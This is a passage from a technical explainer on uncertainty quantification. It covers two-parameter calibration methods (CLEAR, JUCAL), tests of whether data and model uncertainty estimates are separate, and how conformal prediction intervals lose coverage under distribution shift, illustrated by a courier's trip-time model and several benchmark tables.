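In the main experiments, Azizi and co-authors chose the ratio and set the scale on the same held-out data. The rank argument behind the coverage guarantee no longer holds exactly, because the calibration outcomes have influenced the shape of the intervals. The effect is probably small, since the method fits only two numbers and every calibration set had at least 150 examples. Azizi and co-authors warn that smaller sets could lead to overfitting. They also ran a version that chooses the ratio on one half of the held-out data and sets the scale on the other. The courier should likewise use its validation trips to choose the ratio and its calibration trips to set the scale.

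The ratio comes from held-out trips of 20 km or less, which is a more serious problem for the farther address. On these familiar trips, the model arm is small and its weight hardly affects the pinball loss. The table keeps γ₁ at 1.1 and changes only the weight on model uncertainty.

| γ₂ | Interval at 10 km | Interval at 30 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4 to 44.0 | 54.8 to 118.0 |
| 2 | 23.4 to 45.0 | 40.8 to 132.0 |
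| 3 | 22.4 to 46.0 | 26.8 to 146.0 |

Increasing the weight by 1 moves each end of the interval by a minute at 10 km and by 14 minutes at 30 km. These three weights could easily perform about equally well on the held-out trips, so the width of the interval at 30 km is partly arbitrary.

Fitting the weight solves part of the scale problem with ensembles. If the networks' disagreement is twice as large as it should be at every distance, the fitted weight halves and the intervals stay the same. But if the disagreement is too large only past 20 km, we can't detect the error from held-out trips. If the networks all agree past 20 km, the model arm is zero there and no weight will widen the interval.

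Azizi and co-authors also acknowledge that adding the two arms is only one possible choice. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared weighted arms, as is done with standard deviations, would give an interval of about 51 to 118 minutes at 30 km instead of 41 to 132. The simple sum is more cautious because it gives a wider interval.

### The counterpart for classification

For classifiers, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, also fit two numbers. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let zₘ(x) be the scores from network m and z̄(x) the average over the M networks. The corrected probabilities are

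p(x) = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [z̄(x) + c₂ (zₘ(x) − z̄(x))] / c₁ )

Raising c₁ makes every network less confident, which mainly adjusts data uncertainty. Raising c₂ pushes the networks' scores further apart and so adjusts model uncertainty. JUCAL tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest logarithmic loss on held-out data.

Suppose the courier's five networks predict whether a parcel will arrive within a promised time. For a familiar address they all output 90%, so changing c₂ has no effect. For an unfamiliar one they output 55%, 77%, 90%, 96% and 99%, which average 83%. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the average for the unfamiliar address falls to 65%, while the familiar one stays at 90%. The usual correction, temperature scaling, applies a single number to the averaged probabilities, so it can't lower the average for the unfamiliar address without also lowering it for the familiar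 one.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models that classify text, using six datasets both in full and with a tenth of the training data. Compared with existing corrections, JUCAL reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15% and the size of the sets of classes needed for a given coverage by up to 20%. With five networks, it did better on most datasets than temperature scaling with 50 networks, and it took about a tenth of the computation per prediction. The researchers fitted the two numbers on the same validation data they had used to choose the networks. As with CLEAR, the weight on disagreement is fitted to familiar inputs and may be wrong for very different ones.

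## Testing whether the two estimates are separate

CLEAR and JUCAL give each kind of uncertainty its own weight, which helps only if the two estimates measure different things. The courier can't check this the way it checks coverage. Suppose it finally makes a 30 km trip at four in the afternoon. Its ensemble predicted 82 minutes and the trip takes 97. The 15-minute error may come from a traffic jam or from a wrong prediction of the average, and the courier can't tell which from the recorded time. The ensemble splits its total variance into 100 for data uncertainty and 74.8 for model uncertainty, but a split of 150 and 24.8 would fit the trip just as well.

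If many trips had identical inputs, the spread of their times would show the noise directly, but exact repeats are rare once a network has several inputs. Some image datasets come close, because several people label each picture and their disagreement can serve as an estimate of the noise. However, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, point out that people may also disagree because a picture is hard to read, even though it has a right answer that a better model could learn. Repeats also don't show model uncertainty, because they reveal only the error the network happened to make, which can be small by luck.

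Researchers therefore change the training data in a way that should affect one kind of uncertainty, retrain, and compare both estimates. Checking only the estimate that should change isn't enough, because a faulty program that output the total variance as both estimates would pass. Its "data uncertainty" would rise when the noise rose, and its "model uncertainty" would rise when data were removed, even though it didn't separate the two. De Jong and colleagues call the two requirements consistency (each estimate follows its own kind of uncertainty) and orthogonality (it doesn't follow the other kind).

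### Three tests

Each test compares two ensembles with the same design and settings, one trained on all the trips and the other on altered trips. The courier records both uncertainty estimates from each ensemble on the same test trips. A variance estimated from five networks is rough, so the courier should average over many test trips and repeat the training from new random starts.

The table shows a good split for trips that leave at four in the afternoon, assuming the courier has 100 of them near 10 km. Model uncertainty there is roughly the noise variance divided by the number of trips, 40/100 = 0.4.

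| Change to the training trips | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random error with a standard deviation of 5 minutes to each time | Rises from 40 to 65 | Stays small (0.4 to 0.65) | Model uncertainty rises by a large part of the 25 |
| Keep a random quarter of the trips | Stays at 40 | Rises from 0.4 to 1.6 | Data uncertainty changes too |
| Withhold every trip over 15 km | Stays the same | Rises beyond 15 km, hardly changes below | Model uncertainty stays low beyond 15 km, or data uncertainty changes there |

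Adding noise to the training labels should mostly raise data uncertainty, but a small rise in model uncertainty is also correct, because noisier labels make the average harder to estimate. In classification, the usual way to add this noise is to give a share of the training examples random labels. De Jong and colleagues did this for 0% to 100% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. With the entropy formula, model uncertainty stayed fairly steady until every label was random, and then fell. With another common method, in which the network predicts a mean and a variance for each raw class score, both estimates rose together. They advise against adding noise to the inputs instead, because a blurred picture may be harder to learn from without being more ambiguous.

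De Jong and colleagues removed training examples at random, leaving seven dataset sizes from 1% to 100% of the original. They kept the classes balanced and trained for proportionally more passes on the smaller datasets to avoid underfitting. With the entropy formula, estimated model uncertainty fell as the data grew. But on CIFAR-10 the estimate of data uncertainty usually rose, although the photographs were no more ambiguous than before. Overfitting probably made this estimate too low on small datasets, because a network that has memorised a few hundred pictures gives overconfident probabilities, which have low entropy.

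This test applies only where the remaining data are relevant. Removing short trips should hardly affect model uncertainty at 30 km, so a flat result there isn't a failure. Young built a statistical test on this point for simulated problems in which the true model uncertainty can be computed. If the true model uncertainty at an input falls significantly as ordinary data accumulate, those data must be informative about that input. Young's test detected informative data in all ten runs on a problem that had them, and gave no false positives in ten runs on a problem that didn't. A flat curve is inconclusive, because a slow fall looks the same. A falling ensemble estimate may still be inaccurate, because disagreement within the ensemble can shrink for reasons unrelated to the data.

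Withholding a region of the training data is the test closest to the courier's real problem, and the courier knows the true times of the withheld trips. Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues, in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, ran this test on the weekly demand for industrial gas deliveries in 29 series covering seven years. They divided the series into three groups by how much demand varied, removed 98% of the training data for the middle group and compared the retrained models with the originals. For that group, prediction errors rose and the data-uncertainty estimate showed no significant change. Model uncertainty rose for deep ensembles, dropout and random forests (averages of many decision trees), but not significantly for evidential networks.

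Across the experiments on real and simulated data, ensembles and dropout almost always passed, while evidential networks almost always failed. All the methods did poorly when the withheld group had the least variable demand. Removing 100% of a group's data instead of 98% made little difference, perhaps because the networks could still learn from similar weeks in other groups.

The estimate of data uncertainty can also be wrong in a withheld region. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) trained networks on a wavy curve for inputs from 0 to 10, with noise that grew with the input, and tested them on inputs from 10 to 15. The ensemble's noise estimate should have kept growing, but it levelled off. The courier ensemble's estimate of 100 for data uncertainty at 30 km is the same kind of extrapolation.

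### A single score for separation

De Jong and colleagues combine the noise and removal tests into one number, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE). Across the noise levels or dataset sizes, they correlate each estimate with the network's error rate, which stands in for the kind of uncertainty being changed:

UDE = ¼ ( |r(data, noise) − 1| + |r(model, removal) − 1| + |r(data, removal)| + |r(model, noise)| )

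Here r(data, noise) is the correlation between the data-uncertainty estimate and the error rate in the noise test, and the other terms are defined the same way. Perfectly separated estimates score 0. The faulty program that outputs the total uncertainty as both estimates scores 0.5, because all its correlations are about 1.

The table gives averages over four classification datasets. DropConnect switches off random weights, and Flipout draws random changes to the weights from a learned distribution.

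| Method | Predicted variance of class scores | Entropy formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.590 | 0.434 |

None of the methods in the middle column had an average score below 0.5. The entropy formula improved the score for every method, but the scores were still well above 0. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks scored 0.248. Its model-uncertainty estimate had almost no correlation with label noise (0.015), but its data-uncertainty estimate correlated strongly with dataset size (0.947).

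Pretraining made separation worse. Three networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights scored 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks also gave much smaller estimates of model uncertainty, as expected given their shared starting point.

UDE measures whether an estimate changes, regardless of how much. In the courier's noise test, a correct estimate of model uncertainty rises from 0.4 to 0.65 as the noise increases, with r(model, noise) equal to 1, so even an ideal split scores 0.25. The courier should also compare the sizes of the changes.

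### A benchmark with known answers

Wizgall and colleagues generated the outcomes themselves to avoid the problem of missing labels. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets, on subjects such as concrete, wine and bicycle hire, and discarded the outcomes. For each task, they drew a random function from a known family, computed its value at every input and added noise of known variance. Because they knew the family and the noise, they could also work out which functions remained plausible given the training examples. The true data uncertainty is the noise variance. The true model uncertainty is their two-part measure, which adds the variance of the plausible means to the squared gap between the average of those means and the prediction.

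They used three families of functions (Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small neural networks) and four noise patterns, from constant noise to a sudden jump. The training examples covered the whole range of inputs in half the tasks and excluded the outermost fifth in the other half. They repeated each of the 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks ten times. To check the true values, they confirmed that 90% intervals computed from the plausible functions contained the function they had drawn 90% of the time.

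They tested 17 methods and tuned each one on how well its total uncertainty fitted held-out outcomes, so the tuning didn't reward a correct split between model and data uncertainty. They then measured the rank correlation between each estimate and its true value. The correlation is 1 if the estimate ranks the inputs correctly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one.

| Estimate | Lowest rank correlation | Highest rank correlation |
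|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Data uncertainty | 0.42 | 0.86 |

Two methods agreed best with both true values. One was a version of the distance-aware network SNGP that also predicts how the noise varies. The other was the variational latent Gaussian process, which fits one Gaussian process to the mean and another to the logarithm of the noise variance. An ordinary Gaussian process also ranked in the top three for model uncertainty, although it assumes constant noise. Evidential networks ranked near the bottom, along with DEUP, which trains a second network to predict the errors of the first.

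Methods did better when the true function came from a family like their own. Tree-based methods, for example, gained about four places in the ranking when the true function was a sum of trees. But the top three and bottom two methods for model uncertainty were the same for all three families. This result qualifies the earlier finding by Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori that ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty best, at least for numerical outcomes and tabular inputs. The benchmark includes no images or classification tasks, where Gaussian processes on raw inputs are much harder to use.

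The comparison also shows when spectral normalization is useful. SNGP reached a rank correlation of 0.65 with true model uncertainty, compared with 0.38 for a method that also puts a Gaussian process on a network's features but doesn't constrain the network. The two methods differ in other ways, so Wizgall and colleagues retrained eight neural-network methods with spectral normalization. As a control, they retrained the same methods with a strong penalty on large weights, to see whether any kind of regularization would have the same effect.

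For the four methods that estimate model uncertainty from a single network, including Laplace approximations and evidential networks, spectral normalization raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11. The penalty gave at most half of that gain. For the Laplace methods, the gain came from features that better preserved the distances between inputs, and it was larger in deeper networks. Deep ensembles gained nothing, so the courier's ensemble does not need spectral normalization. Dropout also gained nothing, and a method that samples weights from the path of training got worse.

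### Errors that all the networks share

Every method's estimate of model uncertainty followed the variance of the plausible means more closely than the full model uncertainty, so the estimates largely missed the gap between the prediction and the plausible average. Suppose all five of the courier's networks are too simple to follow the curve and predict 5 minutes too little at 18 km. Their disagreement may be only 0.6, but the squared gap is 25. The networks also treat this error as noise, which adds up to 25 to their estimate of data uncertainty. None of the three tests would reveal the error, because it stays the same when the data change. Training a more flexible network might reveal it, if that network's noise estimate is much lower on held-out trips.

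In a 2026 position paper, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue that methods for estimating model uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. The benchmark supports that claim, at least for the shared part of the error. Wizgall and colleagues disagree about what a complete estimate should measure. Jiménez and co-authors consider the expected error over many training sets that could have been collected, but Wizgall and colleagues object that this average hides gaps in the training set that was actually collected. If the courier happens to have almost no trips near 17 km, the model uncertainty there should be high, even if most other samples of its trips would have covered that distance.

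### Why correlated estimates don't prove failure

Earlier studies found that the two estimates were not separate. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori found that the choice of method affected both, though they had expected it to affect only model uncertainty. Flipout, for example, gave almost no model uncertainty even for wrong predictions, and attributed nearly all the uncertainty to the data. De Jong and colleagues later found Flipout among the best methods, but they applied it only to the last layers, with different settings, and used a score that does not account for the size of an estimate.

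In 2023, Wimmer and colleagues pointed out that the entropy formula can't give an input both very high data uncertainty and very high model uncertainty. With two classes, the two add up to at most 1 bit. If every network outputs 0.5 for an address, data uncertainty is 1 bit and model uncertainty must be zero, even if the address is unlike any in the training data.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reported the most pessimistic result in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They tested 12 methods whose uncertainty can be split with the entropy formula. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all 12 on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for 11 of them on CIFAR-10, so they concluded that the formula fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They found a more promising pair of specialised estimators, with a correlation of only 0.15. One measures how far an image's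 features are from the training data, and the other is the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier.

However, if the true quantities correlate, correct estimates of them must too. The average of noisy outcomes is harder to learn, so noisy regions also tend to have high model uncertainty. If the courier's noise variance is 40 at 10 km and 64 at 18 km, with 100 trips at each distance, the model uncertainty is about 0.4 at 10 km and 0.64 at 18 km. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this effect explains a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet, where ambiguous pictures are also rarer. That figure comes partly from the models' own estimates. Wizgall and colleagues could compute the true correlation for their tasks, and it averaged 0.42 with model uncertainty defined as the variance of the plausible means.

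They define excess entanglement as the correlation between the two estimates minus the correlation between the two true values. A positive value means the estimates depend on each other more than they should. For dropout, the estimates correlate at 0.50 and the true values at 0.42, so the excess is 0.08. The last column uses the full model uncertainty, which includes the squared gap. That gap is less related to the noise, so the true correlation is lower.

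| Method | Correlation between estimates | Excess (variance only) | Excess (full model uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP with varying noise | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

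Evidential methods do worst because their model uncertainty is their data uncertainty divided by the evidence count ν. Unless ν varies a lot between inputs, both estimates rank the inputs in the same order. The training penalty also pushes ν down where the noise is high, which raises model uncertainty there.

The 2026 results revise the pessimistic reading of 2024 but don't overturn it. When model uncertainty is defined as variance, most methods' estimates are only slightly more entangled than the true uncertainties. But Mucsányi and colleagues studied image classification, and correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 are still far above their own allowance of 0.45. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain some of the gap on ImageNet, but it can't explain the even higher correlations on CIFAR-10 if, as they say, those networks were trained from scratch.

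Low excess entanglement isn't evidence of accuracy either. A program that outputs random numbers for both estimates would have an excess of −0.42. In the benchmark, the methods with the least excess did not agree best with the true values.

### Why spotting unfamiliar inputs is a poor test

Many papers evaluate model uncertainty by checking whether it is higher for out-of-distribution inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained each method on white wines described by 11 chemical measurements, with generated outcomes as before, then used its model uncertainty to tell red wines from new white ones. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

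Red wines are chemically so different that distance from the training data alone scored 0.98. The methods ranked similarly on this task and in the main benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The researchers then kept only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, about 134 of each. These red wines differed from the white ones in their combinations of measurements, such as low sulfur dioxide with high acidity. The rank correlation with the main benchmark fell to 0.28, and to about zero when model uncertainty was defined as variance only.

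| Method | Score, all wines | Score, equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| SNGP with varying noise | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Distance from the training data | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The ensemble ranked first on the matched wines, but within the white wines it followed the true model uncertainty much less closely than the two methods ranked below it. With the effect of distance removed, its correlation with the true uncertainty was 0.37, compared with 0.76 for SNGP and 0.90 for the variational latent Gaussian process.

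Even a perfect estimate of the variance wouldn't have done well on the matched wines. In the tasks where the researchers could compute the true variance exactly, it was 1.36 times as high for the red wines, and it scored only 0.64. A classifier trained on examples of both colours scored 0.95. Recognising red wine is a different problem from knowing how uncertain a prediction about it should be. The experiment covers a single pair of datasets with few matched wines, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other data.

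Other studies support this. De Jong and colleagues left one class out of the training data and found that data uncertainty detected it about as well as model uncertainty, with average scores of 0.743 and 0.741 when they used ensembles and the entropy formula. Because both estimates pass this test, it can't show that they are separate. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the best detector of corrupted photographs had been tuned on the same corruptions at the same strength, and that it lost its advantage at the next strength up.

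The courier's 30 km address is like the unmatched red wines, because a simple distance check would flag it. A 19 km trip at three in the morning may be more like the matched ones if the courier has driven that far only by day and has made only short trips at night. The firm can imitate that case in the withholding test by removing long evening trips while keeping long daytime trips and short evening ones.

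## How intervals fail when the data change

The 90% guarantee of conformalized quantile regression (CQR) assumes that the courier's calibration trips and its new trips are exchangeable. In practice they often aren't, because the firm gains customers in new districts, the city closes a bridge, or winter slows the traffic. A distribution shift is any such difference between the data used to train and calibrate a model and the data it is later used on.

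### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but trips of any given length take as long as before. In the earlier example, fixed-width intervals covered 95% of trips shorter than 15 km and 70% of longer ones. Short trips made up 80% of the total, so overall coverage was 90%. If a contract with an out-of-town supermarket raises the share of long trips to 60%, overall coverage falls to 80%. If the firm gives up its long trips, coverage rises to 95%.

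A change in the inputs can raise coverage instead of lowering it. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the noise grew with the input, but the intervals had the same width everywhere. When the new inputs clustered towards the less noisy end, coverage rose from 90.0% to 94.6%, and the intervals were 18% wider than they needed to be. Intervals with exactly 90% coverage at every input would keep that coverage under any mix of inputs, so a new mix can lower overall coverage only if conditional coverage already varied across inputs.

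Inputs can also fall outside the range of the training data, like the address 30 km away. Predicting there is extrapolation.

In a conditional shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. Suppose the closed bridge adds 20 minutes to every 10 km trip. The quantile network's interval of 21 to 50 minutes contained nine of the ten recorded trips, but with the delay it would contain only five. The new orders cover the same distances as the old ones, so the courier can't detect this change until it has recorded times for them.

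Coverage can also fall when the distribution of a variable that isn't an input to the network, such as departure time, changes. Of the ten recorded trips, the two that left at five in the afternoon took 41 and 55 minutes, and one of them falls outside the interval. The other eight are inside. If half of the firm's trips start leaving at five, coverage at 10 km drops from 90% to about 75%, even if the distances stay the same.

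All of these changes break exchangeability, so plain CQR's guarantee doesn't hold under any of them. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) explains that they differ in what a better method could recover. For a new mix of inputs, a weighted version of CQR can restore the guarantee if the firm knows how much more or less common each kind of trip has become. For inputs outside the training range, no method that learns only from the old data can guarantee coverage. Weighting also doesn't help when the relation between inputs and outcome changes, because it corrects only the mix of inputs.

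Intervals can keep their coverage even after losing the guarantee. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that is wrong by exactly one unit at every input. An interval extending one unit either side of its prediction covers every outcome, however far the inputs move. The courier's interval for the farther address may also be right, but the calibration trips give no reason to expect that.

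### Why the width at 30 km carries no information about the shift

The courier's first quantile network gives an interval more than twice as wide at 30 km as at 10 km, which readers could mistake for a sign of uncertainty about an unfamiliar distance.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. With distance as the only input, each output of such a network is a chain of straight segments that continues in a straight line after the last bend. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer networks quickly approach a straight line outside the training range, and in its experiments they did so almost immediately.

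The courier's outputs fit this pattern if they rise steadily by 2.2, 2.9 and 4.0 minutes per kilometre from 10 km onwards.

| Distance | Lower end | Median | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 21 | 30 | 50 | 29 |
| 20 km | 43 | 59 | 90 | 47 |
| 30 km | 65 | 88 | 130 | 65 |

The width grows by 1.8 minutes per kilometre because delays grew at that rate on trips the firm recorded.

Suppose drivers join a motorway at 20 km and cover the last 10 km in 6 minutes. The true quantiles at 30 km would be about 49, 65 and 96 minutes. Half of the trips would take less time than the lower end of the network's interval, so its coverage would be below 50%. If drivers stay on ordinary roads, the true quantiles might be 65, 88 and 130 minutes, and coverage would be 90%. The trips of up to 20 km are the same in both cases, so training gives the same network and interval width.

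A better network or more short trips wouldn't change this. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) point out in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that the data determine quantiles outside the range of the training inputs only if the modeller adds an assumption. They assume that a quantile's slope outside the range stays between its smallest and largest slopes inside it. Suppose that, between 1 and 20 km, the lower quantile rises by 1.5 to 3 minutes per kilometre and the upper one by 3 to 6. If they are 43 and 90 minutes at 20 km, then at 30 km the lower quantile could be as low as 58 minutes and the upper one as high as 150. The resulting interval reflects the missing data, because it widens with distance from the recorded trips. It would still miss the quickest motorway trips, because 0.6 minutes per kilometre is below the assumed minimum of 1.5.

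Other networks extrapolate differently. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the predictions of a network with smooth units called GELUs diverged in both directions, although the shape of a single unit suggests they should flatten on one side. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, and that this constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a quantile network, that would be the quantiles of all recorded trip times, so the farther address could get an interval suited to a trip of ordinary length. Whether the interval widens or narrows past 20 km therefore depends on the network's design.

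Quantile regression has the same problem without neural networks. *Engression* (2023) tested 95% intervals from linear quantile regression and from forests of decision trees. The intervals contained about 95% of the training points but failed outside the training range because the estimated quantiles were wrong there.

### A benchmark with graded shifts

Most comparisons of interval methods split one dataset at random, which makes the test examples exchangeable with the rest. Lawal and co-authors compared 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets, splitting each in three ways, with no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. They asked for 95% intervals and repeated every run with five random seeds. They tuned each method using only data from the training side, as a firm would have to before deploying a model.

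With no shift, training and test examples came from the same random split. For the soft shift, records had a lower chance of landing in the training data the higher they were on one physical variable, such as temperature. A record one standard deviation above the average had an 18% chance, and one as far below had an 82% chance. Training and test data overlapped, but the test data leaned towards high values. For the hard shift, the researchers divided the data like this:

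| Dataset | Outcome | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Lower relative speeds | Higher relative speeds |
| Naval | Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
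| Jet engines | Remaining life | One type of fault | A further type of fault |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

The first five are extrapolations. For the jet engines and the air-quality sensor, the inputs overlap and the relation between inputs and outcome changes. (The soft shift for these two also differs from the general recipe, because fault type and date aren't inputs to the models.)

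The next table gives average coverage over the seven datasets. The worst group is the band of inputs or outcomes with the lowest coverage on each dataset, and the width is a percentage of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
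| Dropout at prediction time | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Boosted trees, mean and variance | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Point prediction ± a constant | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
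| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted CQR (answered points only) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |

The last four methods use a calibration set, and without a shift each covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. The uncorrected quantile methods covered too few points even then, in line with the under-coverage that Bai and colleagues found. CQR in this benchmark corrects boosted decision trees, so its 56% coverage under the hard shift isn't a result for a quantile network. The uncorrected quantile network covered 46%.

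Under the soft shift, average coverage fell by a few points for most methods. Coverage was much lower in the worst groups, which in the concrete, yacht and ship datasets were defined by the variable that shifted. Only weighted CQR and the conformal Gaussian process, whose intervals respond to the shift, kept the gap between average and worst-group coverage small.

Under the hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. Coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two where the relation between inputs and output changed. The methods' rankings by interval score varied from dataset to dataset, and a statistical test showed no consistent difference between them, though with only seven datasets it could have missed a moderate one.

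Coverage fell most where point predictions got worse. Typical errors grew 1.4-fold on the power plant data and 70-fold on the yacht data, and across methods and datasets the growth in error had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the coverage lost. A firm that records even a few outcomes from a new region can get an early warning by comparing its errors there with its earlier ones. But good point predictions don't guarantee good intervals. The three methods with the smallest errors under the hard shift covered only 40% to 55% of outcomes, because their intervals didn't widen as their errors grew.

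The air-quality sensor is the benchmark's only example of deployment over time. In one run, CQR and the Gaussian process both covered at least 93% of held-out hours from the earlier months, so testing on those hours would not have revealed a problem. From December to March, monthly coverage was between 86% and 93% for CQR and between 69% and 74% for the Gaussian process.

### How each family of methods failed

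Decision trees predict a constant beyond their last split. In the energy dataset, tree-based methods predicted a heating load of 22.8 for buildings with 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, but the true average was 25.4. Their coverage there was 2% to 4%, and in the yacht dataset it was zero. Conformal correction didn't help, because the size of the correction is calculated from inputs where the intervals are already roughly right.

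Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, and so had the highest coverage of the methods that always make a prediction. How much they widen depends on the kernel, the formula for how quickly the correlation between outcomes falls as their inputs get farther apart. On the naval data, the default kernel covered every test point, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes and therefore useless. The kernel that did best on the validation data reduced the width by 30% but lowered coverage to 80%. For the conformal version, coverage fell from 100% to 54%.

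Deep ensembles gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between width and error, but the intervals were too narrow overall. Each network in an ensemble extends the trend it learned, and the disagreement between networks understates how wrong that trend can be. Multiplying the widths by a constant might fix this, but Lawal and colleagues didn't test it, and the training data may not be enough to determine the right constant.

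Quantile networks also extend a trend, and they had the worst point predictions under the hard shift. Their results varied, as the earlier motorway example would suggest. They had the best interval score of any method on the power plant data, where the trend presumably held, but their coverage averaged only 46%.

### When weighted CQR declined to answer

Weighted CQR gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. When too few do, it returns an infinite interval, which the researchers count as an abstention. Under the hard shift, it abstained on 85% of test points on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets.

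| Dataset | Abstained, soft shift | Abstained, hard shift | Coverage of the rest, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 54% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 76% | 100% | – |
| Naval | 0% | 100% | – |
| Jet engines | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 0% | 68% | 95% |

The method was right to abstain on the extrapolations, because the calibration data contain nothing relevant to them. On concrete, it still answered about eight test points per run, but its intervals covered only two thirds of them. Coverage was good on the jet engines and the air-quality sensor, but it is not guaranteed there, because the relation between inputs and targets had changed while the inputs still resembled the calibration data.

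Under the soft shift, the method abstained because it had too little calibration data. Unequal weights reduce the effective size of a calibration set. On the yacht data, the effective size was about seven examples, and a 95% interval needs at least 19 to be finite. Giving the method the exact weights didn't help. It abstained on 28% of points, compared with 26% with estimated weights.

### Tuning and splitting the data

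Tuning chooses a method's settings, such as the size of a network, by their performance on held-out data. Lawal and colleagues compared how much tuning improved results on validation data and on test data. The rank correlation between the two was 0.33 without a shift, 0.40 under the soft shift and 0.04 under the hard shift. Under the hard shift, the tuned models beat the default settings in 49% of runs. The effect of tuning varied widely. It made the conformal Gaussian process's interval score 419% worse on the naval data and 60% better on the energy data. The courier faced the same problem with CLEAR, when trips of up to 20 km hardly constrained the weight on model uncertainty at 30 km.

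A shift can also arise within a single dataset, as in the jet-engine data, where each engine contributes many records. When the researchers split an engine's records between the training and calibration sets, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 points and the intervals were 10% to 30% narrower. The model had trained on those engines, so its calibration errors were smaller than its errors on new engines. If the courier's trips come from 20 drivers, the company should keep each driver's trips together when it splits the data. Otherwise its intervals will be too narrow for the next driver it hires.

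The benchmark is limited because three of the datasets come from simulators, the training sets had at most 3,000 rows, and each dataset was split into familiar and unfamiliar data in only one way. A different split would change the figures, but the intervals would probably still fail badly under extrapolation.

### An earlier benchmark on images

Neural networks on images showed the same weakness three years earlier. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested ten methods, five of which can abstain from predicting, on 12 datasets in which a network predicts a number from a small image. They adjusted every method's intervals to 90% coverage on validation data, using the same procedure as CQR, and then measured coverage on the test data.

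Two of the datasets had no shift, four were artificially shifted versions of those two, and six had real shifts. The table gives coverage for three of the methods that produce an interval for every input. The ensemble consists of five networks that each predict a mean and a variance.

| Dataset | Point prediction ± a constant | Quantile network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, no shift | 91% | 90% | 90% |
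| Cell counts outside the training range | 55% | 52% | 59% |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 87% | 82% | 87% |
| Heart volume, different phase of the heartbeat | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| Brain tumour size, new scans | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| Skin lesion size, new country | 71% | 72% | 82% |
| Cell nuclei in tissue, new hospital | 84% | 68% | 55% |
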